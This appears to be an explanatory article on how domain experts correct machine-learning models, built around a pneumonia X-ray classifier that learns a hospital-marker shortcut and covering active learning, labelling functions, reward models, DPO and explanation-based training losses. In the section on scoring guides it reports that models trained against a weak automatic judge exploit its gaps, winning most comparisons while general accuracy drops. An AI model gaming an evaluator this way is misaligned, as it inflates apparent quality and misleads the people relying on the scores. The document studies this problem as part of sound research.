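# How domain experts correct machine-learning models, and what this does to trust and reliance

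## What does it mean to correct a model?

Human-in-the-loop machine learning is the practice of building or improving a model with repeated input from people, rather than from a fixed dataset alone. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match, as closely as possible, the answers people have already given for a large set of cases. The people in the loop are often domain experts, such as doctors, lawyers or biologists, who know the subject but need not know any machine learning. Computer scientists study how an expert's objections can improve a model. Psychologists and researchers in human factors (the study of people working with machines) study when people follow a machine's advice and when they should.

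Suppose a radiologist works with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and this one scores chest X-rays for pneumonia. It was trained on X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", with no description of what pneumonia looks like. From these, the model learned to use features, or properties of the image, that tended to occur with one label or the other. The software shows an explanation beside each score, in this case a heatmap that colours the regions that contributed most. On one flagged scan, the heatmap is nearly dark over the lungs but bright over a small metal token in the corner, which a technician placed there to mark the patient's left or right side. Tokens differ between hospitals, and one hospital in the training data had far more pneumonia than the others, so its token became associated with the "pneumonia" label. The token is a shortcut, a feature that predicts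 the label in the training data but isn't medical evidence for the diagnosis.

### How a hospital marker comes to predict pneumonia

The radiologist is hypothetical, but researchers have documented faults of this kind. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was labelled on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. A model trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems, but 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A rule that ignored the image and ranked scans by their hospital system's pneumonia rate scored 0.861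 on the new scans from the first two systems.

To test whether the difference in rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, it was 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because the data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is large.

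The study's heatmaps of metal tokens came from a separate network trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia classifier. In that network, the token was only one cue among many. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Even if our radiologist had every token painted out, the pneumonia classifier might still identify the hospital from the rest of the image.

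DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested disease classifiers by swapping the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. Adding a marker of the style common among positive scans raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

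### Overriding an output and correcting a model

The radiologist's quickest option is to reject the flag and write "no pneumonia" in her report. This is an override, which replaces one output but leaves the model unchanged, so the next scan with the same token gets the same inflated score. A correction changes the model itself, and therefore its outputs on future cases.

An override can become a correction if somebody stores it and uses it in training. Stübinger and Grosch (2026) argue in *Closing the AI-Loop*, a review of human-in-the-loop methods, that this rarely happens systematically and that valuable knowledge is wasted as a result. Their source for the claim dates from 2009, so it is hard to say how well it describes the software that hospitals buy now. Training on overrides also carries a risk, because a mistake that would have affected one patient can then affect every later patient.

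### The correction loop

Correction works as a cycle, and in the radiologist's case one turn of it looks like this:

1. The model predicts. It gives a new scan a score, and the software flags the scan if the score passes a threshold.
2. The expert inspects the output, along with the explanation if the system offers one.
3. The expert corrects what is wrong, in a form that the training software can use. A remark to a colleague in the corridor does not count.
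4. An engineer or an automatic process updates the model, usually by further training with the correction included, sometimes by changing the model's internal numbers directly.
5. Somebody tests the updated model on new cases, which played no part in the correction.

Stübinger and Grosch draw the cycle with three steps (training, results and human review) and no separate test. Testing should be a separate step, because an update can correct the model's output on the scan that prompted it but leave its output on other scans no better, or make it worse.

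Inspecting a model's heatmaps is a weaker check than it seems. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions from each, across NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the model and the site, between 47% and 66% of the positive flags were false alarms. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. Wrong flags usually looked as anatomically sensible as right ones, and adding this measure to an error detector that already used the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. No radiologists took part, so the result concerns the information in the heatmaps, not how a reader would use them. Still, it suggests that a heatmap that lights up the lungs is poor evidence that the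 answer is right, even though one that lights up a metal token is a good reason to investigate.

Testing our repaired classifier on data from a new hospital can expose some shortcuts but miss others. DeGrave and colleagues found that their models lost half their predictive performance on outside data, but also that some shortcuts still worked there. Networks could detect a patient's sex at new hospitals, for instance, and sex may correlate with the diagnosis in both places. Zech and colleagues suggest a clearer example, though they did not test it. A classifier for collapsed lung might learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model could do well at many hospitals and then fail in the emergency department, where the patient has no tube yet. A test on outside data therefore needs to be paired with one that targets the suspected shortcut directly, such as the marker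 swap.

### Four things an expert can correct

In step three, the radiologist can correct the answer, the reasons, an intermediate judgement or a rule, and each kind of correction provides different information.

Correcting the answer means supplying the right label, which specifies what the output should have been but not why. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the field, illustrates this limit with an email sorter. A user can label a colleague's message about baseball as personal, but the label gives her no direct control over which words the sorter uses. The problem can be worse for the radiologist. If the patient with the suspicious token does have pneumonia, the model's answer is correct and there is nothing to relabel, even though the grounds for the answer are worthless.

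An expert can also correct the model's reasons for a prediction. A radiologist might mark a token in the image as irrelevant, or outline the cloudy patch in the lower lung that should have decided the matter. The part she outlines is called a rationale. It separates evidence from coincidence within a single case, which a label cannot do, and Teso and colleagues argue that a handful of such explanations is often as useful as many labels. However, the outline only shows where to look, not what the radiologist took the patch to mean.

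Some models first estimate concepts, which are human-readable findings such as "fluid around the lung" or "enlarged heart", and then compute the answer from them. A radiologist can correct one of these intermediate judgements, for example by changing fluid from "present" to "absent". Her correction shows which step was wrong. A heatmap may not show this, because it can highlight the same part of the chest whether the model wrongly detected fluid or correctly detected it but drew the wrong conclusion. These two errors need different repairs.

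A rule covers many cases at once. "Nothing outside the patient's body may raise the score" applies to tokens, printed text and cables, including kinds that the radiologist has never seen. The expert who writes a rule does the generalising, whereas the other three corrections start from particular scans and rely on training to generalise from them. However, an error in a rule affects every case it covers, and a rule needs something in the data to refer to. In the loan example that Teso and colleagues use, a rule can mention salary and age because the data have columns for them. An X-ray is a grid of grey values with no column for "token", so somebody must first build a way to find the tokens.

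### From relevance feedback to explanatory interactive learning

The earliest of these corrections were about answers. Relevance feedback in document search dates from the 1960s. A user marked which of the returned documents were useful, and the program revised the query to find more like them. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, trace the interactive branch of machine learning to query learning, a theoretical framework from the 1980s in which an algorithm learns an unknown concept by asking an "oracle" questions. Active learning applies the same idea to labels. The algorithm asks a person to label the cases it is likely to learn most from, often those where its prediction is least certain.

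Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive machine learning*, let the user choose which pixels to label. Their tool, Crayons, allowed people with no background in machine learning to build a classifier for parts of an image by painting. A user brushed over a few pixels of a hand and a few of the background, looked at how the classifier divided the picture, and painted more wherever it was wrong. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, later distinguished such systems by their updates, which are rapid (the user sees the effect at once), focused (each update changes one aspect of the model) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). They contrast these systems with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures, met the biochemists to hear what was wrong with the grouping, and recomputed everything before the next meeting.

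Amershi and colleagues also collected evidence that people dislike serving as oracles. In one experiment, a robot constantly questioned its human teachers, and some participants reported that they "turn their brain off". In another, researchers showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and invited them to comment freely. Their roughly 500 comments went well beyond saying what was right or wrong. People proposed new features and wanted to change the weights of existing ones.

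Explanatory debugging, which Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2010, let users give comments like these. Their later prototype, EluciDebug, showed the words behind an email's classification and let the user raise or lower each word's importance. In 2019 Teso and Kersting combined this approach with active learning. In their method, explanatory interactive learning, the model explains its prediction and the user can correct both the prediction and the explanation, so a radiologist could correct a misplaced heatmap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most widely used related method, people rate only a language model's responses, and the ratings guide further training.

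### Trust and reliance

The standard reference on trust and reliance is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that drew on psychology, sociology and organisational research. They define trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so the radiologist relies on the classifier when she acts on its output, whatever she thinks of it.

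Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs.

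Trust and reliance are different, although people do tend to use what they trust. Suppose our radiologist, who has thought poorly of the classifier since she saw the token, gets a flag on a scan where she can find nothing. She orders a follow-up scan because it would be a small burden on the patient and a missed pneumonia could do great harm. She has followed the advice despite her low trust, and if the follow-up reveals pneumonia, she was right to. *Trust Us* sets out a simple model of trust in AI that accounts for cases like hers. In the model, people weigh their attitude against the risk they perceive before they form an intention to act. Lee and See describe the opposite mismatch, in which operators trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace a record of what people did.

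The radiologist both relies on the model and corrects it, and each affects the other. If she accepts its flags without checking them, she won't notice the token and so won't correct the model. If she rejects flags without checking them and the hospital trains the model on her rejections, some of the training labels will be wrong. After the model is updated, her experience with the old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

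It is unclear whether taking part in the repair helps the radiologist who reported the token judge the result. The 2022 preprint of *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, by Teso and colleagues, stated that explanations that reveal a model's faults help users calibrate their trust, especially when users can watch the model change. The journal version states only that such explanations may help. Wondimu and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, which found that giving feedback can lower people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, even when the feedback has made it more accurate. If that finding applies here, the radiologist could end up trusting the repaired classifier less than a colleague who never noticed anything wrong.

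## How does a model learn from experts' labels and corrected answers?

When the radiologist changes a scan's label from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" and the hospital adds the scan to its training data, the model has one more example to fit. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total loss, which measures how badly it fits the examples. For a classifier, the usual loss on each example is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the expert's label. If the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.95 and the radiologist rejects it, p is 0.05 and the loss is 4.32 bits. If she confirms it, the loss is 0.07 bits. A corrected mistake therefore influences training much more than a confirmation does, although it is still one example among thousands and may not change the model much by itself.

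In *A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology*, Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues (2024) built this kind of correction into Rhino-Cyt, a tool that sorts cells from the lining of the nose into nine types. Physicians can correct the tool's results and start a simple retraining without an engineer. Specialists in nasal cells tried the redesigned tool in a usability test, which examined how they worked with it and so doesn't show how much their corrections improved the classifier.

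An expert's time limits how many examples can be labelled. If a hospital has 100,000 unlabelled scans and the radiologist can label 300, someone has to choose which scans to label.

### Letting the model choose what to label

Active learning leaves that decision to the model. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, describe the standard procedure, which for our radiologist would go as follows:

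1. She labels a small starting set, and the software trains a first model on it.
2. The model scores every scan in the unlabelled pool.
3. A query strategy, which is a formula for ranking scans by how useful their labels would be, picks a batch.
4. She labels the batch, and the software moves it from the pool to the training set.
5. The software retrains the model and goes back to step 2, until the budget runs out or some other stopping rule applies.

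The best-known query strategy is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. One measure of uncertainty is entropy. For two possible labels, where p is the probability of pneumonia, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is the loss that the model would suffer on average if its own probabilities were right. Take three scans with scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.52:

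| Score for pneumonia | Loss if she answers "pneumonia" | Loss if she answers "no pneumonia" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.52 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

For the first scan, the entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. The third scan has the highest entropy, so it goes to the radiologist.

*To Label or Not to Label* (2025) lists two other common measures. Least-confidence sampling picks the case whose top label has the lowest probability, and margin sampling picks the case with the smallest gap between the top two labels. With only two labels, all three measures give the same ranking, but with more labels the rankings can differ. Suppose a model gives three possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on one scan, and 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 on another. Margin sampling picks the first scan because its top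 two diagnoses are almost tied. Entropy and least-confidence sampling both pick the second, which has the higher entropy (1.54 bits against 1.07) and the lower top probability. Stübinger and Grosch explain a different approach, query-by-committee, which trains several models and picks the cases on which their predictions differ.

Uncertainty sampling can miss confident errors, including those caused by the fault in our example. Suppose the scan with a score of 0.95 is the one with the metal token, and the patient is healthy. Correcting it would produce the largest loss in the table, so the model would learn the most from it. But the entropy is computed from the model's own probabilities, which the token has made wrong. The scan therefore has low entropy and isn't selected, and an expert who labels only what the software selects may never see it.

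### When active learning beats random selection

The natural baseline for a query strategy is the same number of labels on randomly chosen cases. Researchers usually simulate the expert by hiding the labels in an already labeled dataset and revealing each one when the strategy selects that case. The results therefore concern the number of labels and show little about the hours a real doctor would spend.

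Studies have reached conflicting results about which query strategies work best. Among the earlier studies that Gonsior and colleagues collected, one found that uncertainty sampling by entropy beat random selection across multiple datasets, while another found that random selection beat most active strategies in 89% of its experiments. To find out why, they ran about 4.6 million combinations of dataset, query strategy, batch size, type of model and other settings, on 92 datasets. When they drew fewer than about 2,000 combinations at random, the ranking of strategies varied widely from draw to draw. With 4,000 or more, it nearly always resembled the ranking from the full set. A small study is therefore weak evidence that one strategy is best. Software details also mattered a great deal, and the results of two public implementations of one strategy, QUIRE, had a correlation of only 44.5%.

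Active learning needs a first model good enough for its uncertainty to be a useful guide to which cases to label. In *Learning What Can Be Picked*, a 2026 study of fruit-harvesting robots, active learning generally beat random selection once the starting set had 30 to 50 labels, with the largest advantage in the early rounds. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) identifies three situations in which it can perform the same as or worse than random selection: a cold start with too few labels, large batches, and data that differ from the training data. Large batches are a problem because the most uncertain cases often resemble each other, so the expert ends up labelling near-copies.

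In one of the most careful tests, *nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025) compared five active strategies with three kinds of random selection for segmenting 3D medical scans, which means outlining structures such as organs and tumours. It used four datasets, with three labelling budgets for each. All five active strategies beat plain random selection, but plain random selection uses many of its picks on regions with nothing to outline, because most of a 3D scan is background. No active strategy reliably beat a random method that aimed about two thirds of its picks at anatomical structures.

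The results varied by dataset. Active learning helped with kidney tumours and with the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, but made little difference with the heart. On a set with 15 organs, it was generally worse than the random methods. The regions it chose there clustered on certain organs, and some of the resulting models missed small ones such as the adrenal glands altogether. Entropy was the best active strategy overall but did poorly on small labelling budgets, where the regions it chose were too similar. It also chose regions with more structures in them, which probably take longer to outline, so labelling fewer regions may save proportionally less working time, or none.

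Choosing a strategy is also risky. On one dataset in *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026), where lower scores are better, the best single strategy scored 0.49, random selection 0.79 and the worst strategy 0.97, and the researchers could only identify the best one afterwards. Dividing the budget equally among strategies is a sensible hedge, and it scored 0.62. The choice mattered less in *ALPET* (2025), which trained models to spot sentences in the Catalan, Basque and Albanian Wikipedias that need a citation. The strategies that beat random selection there often did so only marginally.

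Practitioners are understandably hesitant to use active learning. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of researchers and developers who work on language software, found the same obstacles as a survey from over 15 years earlier: complicated set-up, uncertain savings and poor tools. For a hospital, the *nnActive* result suggests first trying random selection guided by the radiologist, who already knows roughly where the interesting cases are. This takes little effort and is hard to beat. Whichever method the hospital uses, it should test the model on a separate random sample, because active learning deliberately selects unusual scans.

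### Writing rules that label many cases

After labelling a few hundred cases, an expert may notice that she keeps applying the same few rules. A labelling function is such a rule written as a short program. It takes a case and returns a label, or nothing if the rule doesn't apply. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives an example for finding statements in medical papers that a chemical causes a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the two names, the function returns "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. Otherwise it returns nothing.

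Their system, Snorkel, lets experts write many such functions and run them over a whole unlabelled collection. The functions are often wrong and often contradict each other, so Snorkel estimates how far to trust each one from how often it agrees with the others, without using any correct labels. Suppose three functions never abstain, make their errors independently, and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The 90% function will agree with each of the others on 58% of cases, while the two weaker ones will agree with each other on only 52%. The three accuracies can be calculated from these agreement rates, provided that the functions are better than guessing.

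In the simplest version of Snorkel's model, the vote of a function with accuracy α has weight ½ ln(α / (1 − α)). A function that is 90% accurate has a weight of 1.10, and one that is 60% accurate has a weight of 0.20. If one 90% function returns "true" and two 60% functions return "false", a majority vote gives "false", but the weighted vote gives "true", with a probability of 0.80 if the two answers are equally common beforehand. Snorkel then trains an ordinary model on these probabilities so that it can learn to handle cases that none of the functions cover.

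The accuracy estimates can be wrong when the functions are not independent. Two functions that search for the same misleading phrase will often agree, which inflates their estimated accuracy. Snorkel is designed to detect such correlations and correct for them.

Labelling functions can also help with X-rays, for which rules are hard to write. Ratner and colleagues worked with radiologists to write functions that read the text reports accompanying 3,851 X-ray studies, and used the resulting labels to train a classifier on the images. It reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 when they averaged the functions' votes. The functions were needed only for training, so the finished classifier could score an X-ray that had no report.

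### The Snorkel user study and what followed

Ratner and colleagues also tested whether subject experts could write these functions. They invited 15 researchers to a workshop, all of whom could program in Python and had backgrounds in areas such as bioinformatics and clinical informatics. On the first day, the participants received instruction and had 2.5 hours to write functions, and 14 of them produced results that the team could score. For comparison, the team trained models on about 2,500 labels from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which is the number one worker could produce in seven hours at ten seconds per label.

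The participants' models averaged an F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for the models trained on crowd labels. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 100. Eight of the 14 participants' models matched or beat the models trained on hand-labelled data. Results depended heavily on who wrote the rules, with individual scores ranging from 12.0 to 48.7.

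This is encouraging, but the task was to find mentions of married couples in text, which requires no biomedical knowledge. The study therefore showed that biomedical researchers who can program can learn to write rules in a day. It did not compare experts' rules with experts' labels. The paper also claims that experts built models 2.8 times faster. That figure is seven hours divided by 2.5, which seems to leave out the time spent on instruction.

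In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how many correct labels a model needs to match models that have also learned from rules. They were responding to an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues, which had found that 50 correct labels were often as good as certain rule-based methods. If that held generally, few experts would need to write rules. On four of six older datasets, the model trained only on labels caught up with fewer than 200 examples, which largely supports Zhu and colleagues. But most of those tasks were simple, with few categories. On two harder tasks, one of which sorted bank customers' questions into 77 types, the model needed more than 1,000 examples.

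In the test most relevant to experts, the model had to sort sentences from online terms of service by type of unfair clause. A law graduate student wrote the rules. Even with all 200 available examples, labels alone stayed about 5 percentage points behind the rules. However, the rule writers also looked at labelled examples to find patterns, 24 for the legal task and 250 for several others. Rules seem most worthwhile when there are many categories or when an expert can state what distinguishes them, and least worthwhile when an afternoon of labelling would be enough.

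Other researchers have tried to reduce the work of writing rules. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) uses code-generating models to write them and reports promising results compared with human-written rules. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of correctly labelled examples to repair faulty rules, changing as few of the rules' outputs on those examples as possible. An expert can then correct a rule by correcting cases. *SALUS* (2026) uses labelling functions to find errors in the answer keys of benchmarks for translating plain-language questions into database queries, where checking every answer by hand would take too much expert time.

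### Correcting a language model's answer

A language model outputs text, so there is rarely a single right label. Suppose the radiologist uses a language model to draft the summary of a report. The draft reads "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe", and she changes it to "Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe, possibly pneumonia". Her edit can become training data in two ways.

The first method treats her version as a demonstration. A language model writes text piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. Training on a demonstration raises the probability of each piece of her text, given the same request and the pieces before it. The loss is the classifier's loss from earlier, summed over her text. This teaches the model what a good summary looks like, but it does not use the draft she rejected.

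The second way keeps both versions and records that she preferred hers. Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, called its reward. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is the reward of the preferred answer, r₂ is the reward of the other, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithm here is the natural one. If her version has a reward of 1.2 and the draft has 0.4, the difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the rewards were the other way round, the loss would be 1.17, and training would push them apart much harder. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss. Once the reward model is trained, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

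Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. In place of the reward, it uses a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability when training began. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula. When an expert edits a model's draft, everything before the first change is identical in both versions, so those terms cancel and the training signal comes from the edit and what follows it. However, the loss can fall even if both versions become less probable, as long as the draft's probability falls by a larger factor. Developers who want the model to write like the expert may therefore want to use her text as a demonstration as well.

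A physician can't compare thousands of answers, so active learning tries to select the most useful comparisons. Oh and colleagues found that it gave little or no improvement over random pairs of answers and took about 20 times as long per round. They tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters (internal numbers), which is small for a language model. Their method chose requests on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of answers that differed most in reward. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs but kept it with active selection. Other models supplied all the preferences, so the result may not carry over to specialists, whose judgements cost far more and may contain things the model hasn't learned. The extra computing time would matter less with specialists, but the method would still have to improve on random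 pairs.

An expert can also give feedback without rewriting the answer. She might write a critique, such as "this overstates the certainty", which a model can use to revise the draft. If she approves the revision, it can serve as a demonstration or as the preferred answer in a pair. She might instead write a scoring guide that, for example, gives three points for stating the location, two for stating the uncertainty, and minus four for recommending a drug. A second model applies the guide to new answers, and the total serves as the reward. A summary that states the location, omits the uncertainty, and recommends a drug would score −1.

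A scoring guide, like a labelling function, applies one piece of expert work to any number of cases, so any gap in it affects them all. Models will learn to exploit such gaps during training. When Oh and colleagues used a weak model as the judge, the trained models often won over 90% of its comparisons while their accuracy on general tests fell by more than 10%. A rising score from an automatic judge is therefore poor evidence that an expert's guide has worked. Better evidence would come from experts who rate the new answers without knowing which model wrote them, and from a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of feedback from non-specialists. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the improvement came from the expertise or just from the extra training.

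### Right answers for bad reasons

In all of these methods, the expert judges the answer, and the training algorithm determines which features of the input account for it. Even a correct judgment can therefore leave the model relying on an irrelevant feature, as when the patient with the metal token does have pneumonia. If the model's score for pneumonia is 0.95 and the radiologist confirms the label, the loss is 0.07 bits, and training barely changes the model. This small change may even strengthen the link between the token and the disease.

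More labels can help if they include enough healthy patients with tokens and sick patients without them, because the token then stops predicting the label. But someone has to suspect the token before they know to collect those scans. Explanatory interactive learning is more direct because it shows experts the model's reasons. The review *Interactive machine learning* points out that an expert who sees these reasons can tell whether the fault lies in the label or in the rule that produced it.

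## How can experts correct a model's reasons during training?

A radiologist who confirms that a patient has pneumonia gives the training software only a label. She could also outline the cloudy patch on the X-ray that convinced her. In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko proposed something similar for text. They asked people who were sorting film reviews into positive and negative to highlight the passages that justified each label, and called these passages annotator rationales. For each review, they made contrast examples, which were copies with highlighted passages removed, and trained a classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. A classifier that relied on other parts of the review would be equally confident about both, so training would push it towards the highlighted words.

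In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a toy dataset of five-by-five-pixel images in four colours, split into two classes. In class 1, the four corner pixels all match and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In class 2, neither is true. A model that checks only the corners and a model that checks only the top row are both right on every image, so more labels from the same dataset can't separate them. With ordinary training, the model learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

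Marking can also reduce the number of labels a model needs. When the researchers marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the model reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. But marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set was fairly large. Ross and colleagues suspect this is because the top-row rule is harder to learn. An expert who rules out an easy shortcut may therefore need to supply more data for the model to learn the harder, valid rule.

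### The "right for the right reasons" loss

In this method, the expert marks what should not matter. Her marks form a mask A, in which Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the prediction loss from the previous section, now with natural logarithms. ŷₙₖ is the model's predicted probability for class k, and yₙₖ is 1 if k is the expert's label and 0 otherwise.

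The second term is new. Its input gradient, ∂/∂xₙⱼ, measures how much the model's output would change if feature j changed slightly. Multiplying by Aₙⱼ removes every feature that the expert hasn't marked, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. If she marks nothing on an example, the term is zero there, so she can mark only a few scans.

The third term sums the squares of the model's parameters, θᵢ. It keeps them small, a standard precaution against fitting chance patterns in the training data. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

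Take a logistic model with two features, a cloudy patch in the lung (x₁) and the hospital marker (x₂), each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its probability of pneumonia is p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 1.3), where σ is the function that turned reward differences into probabilities in the previous section. With two classes, the sum inside the second term is log p + log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the marker is (1 − 2p)w₂. If the radiologist has marked x₂ as irrelevant, the penalty before scaling is therefore

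(1 − 2p)² w₂².

Two versions of this model agree on a scan that has both the patch and the marker:

| | Relies on the marker | Relies on the lung |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the patch, w₁ | 0.5 | 3 |
| Weight of the marker, w₂ | 3 | 0.5 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prediction loss | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Penalty before scaling | 5.76 | 0.16 |
| Probability with the marker removed | 0.31 | 0.85 |

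The two models have the same prediction loss on this scan. They also have the same weight penalty, since both have the same two weights in a different order. With λ₁ at 0.02, the new term adds 0.115 to the first model's loss and only 0.003 to the second's, so training favours the second model, which relies on the lung.

At a probability of 0.5, the factor (1 − 2p) is zero, so there is no penalty however large the marker's weight. At 0.52, the penalty is only 0.014 for a weight of 3. Uncertainty sampling selects scans with probabilities near 0.5, so a radiologist who marks only those scans will at first have almost no effect through this term. The penalty grows if training then makes the model more confident. Using only the predicted class's log probability would instead make the penalty small for confident predictions. For a weight of 3, it would be 2.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.09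 at 0.9. Ross and colleagues tried both versions and found the sum over classes slightly more stable.

Developers usually choose a constant like λ₁ by testing accuracy on held-out data. That fails here because the held-out scans contain the same tokens as the training scans, so a model that relies on the tokens still scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far stronger penalty outweighed the labels so much that the model's predictions were no better than guesses.

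The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added to one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. The same network scored 96% on digits without squares, and the penalty raised the test score to that level. The method also worked on a table of tumour measurements to which the researchers had added irrelevant measurements of iris flowers. Because they had planted the shortcuts themselves, they could write perfect masks without an expert.

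In a hospital, somebody has to notice that a model is using a shortcut before an expert can correct it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes detection as a prerequisite for many correction methods. Ross and colleagues partly avoid this requirement. Their software trains a model, masks the features with the largest gradients, trains another model that has to avoid them, and repeats. An expert can then inspect the models' explanations and choose a model. On the digits with grey squares, a single repetition recovered the normal accuracy, although some later models went back to using the squares.

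### CAIPI and the altered copies

Another way to correct a model's reasons is to change the training data and leave the loss alone. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, an early version of their 2019 paper on explanatory interactive learning, introduced an algorithm for this called CAIPI. The name is short for caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because they used an explainer called LIME. LIME removes parts of an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. CAIPI follows the active-learning loop from the previous section, but the steps after the query strategy picks an example are different:

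1. The software shows the expert the model's prediction and its explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the right label. If it is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, she marks that part.
3. For each marked part, the software makes c copies of the example. It changes the marked part in every copy and keeps the label.
4. The software adds the example and its copies to the training set and retrains the model.

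If c is 3 and the radiologist marks both a token and a strip of printed text, the software adds six copies. It can fill a marked part with random values, with a chosen alternative, or with the same part of another example from the same class. The last option would be a poor choice for the token because most other scans with pneumonia come from the same hospital and have the same token. The copies would therefore preserve the link she wants to break.

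The copies work because they make the ordinary prediction loss differ between the two models in the table, with no extra term. If the software erases the marker from the scan and keeps the label "pneumonia", the model that relies on the marker gives that label a probability of 0.31, for a loss of 1.17. The model that relies on the lung gives it a probability of 0.85, for a loss of 0.17.

CAIPI therefore works with any kind of model and any explainer that highlights parts of the input, whereas the penalty needs a model whose gradients the software can compute. The penalty's advantage is that nobody has to edit an image. It measures sensitivity to very small changes, while CAIPI trains on whole replacements, which can do harm if they are careless. If the software blanks out tokens only on scans with pneumonia, a blank corner becomes a new clue to pneumonia. To avoid this, the radiologist should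 have the software alter healthy scans too.

Teso and Kersting compared the two methods on pictures of clothing with the same kind of corner square. Without corrections, a network scored 48% on a test set with random shades. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding three or five raised it to 85%, about the same as with the penalty. A program stood in for the user and gave complete, error-free corrections for every training image.

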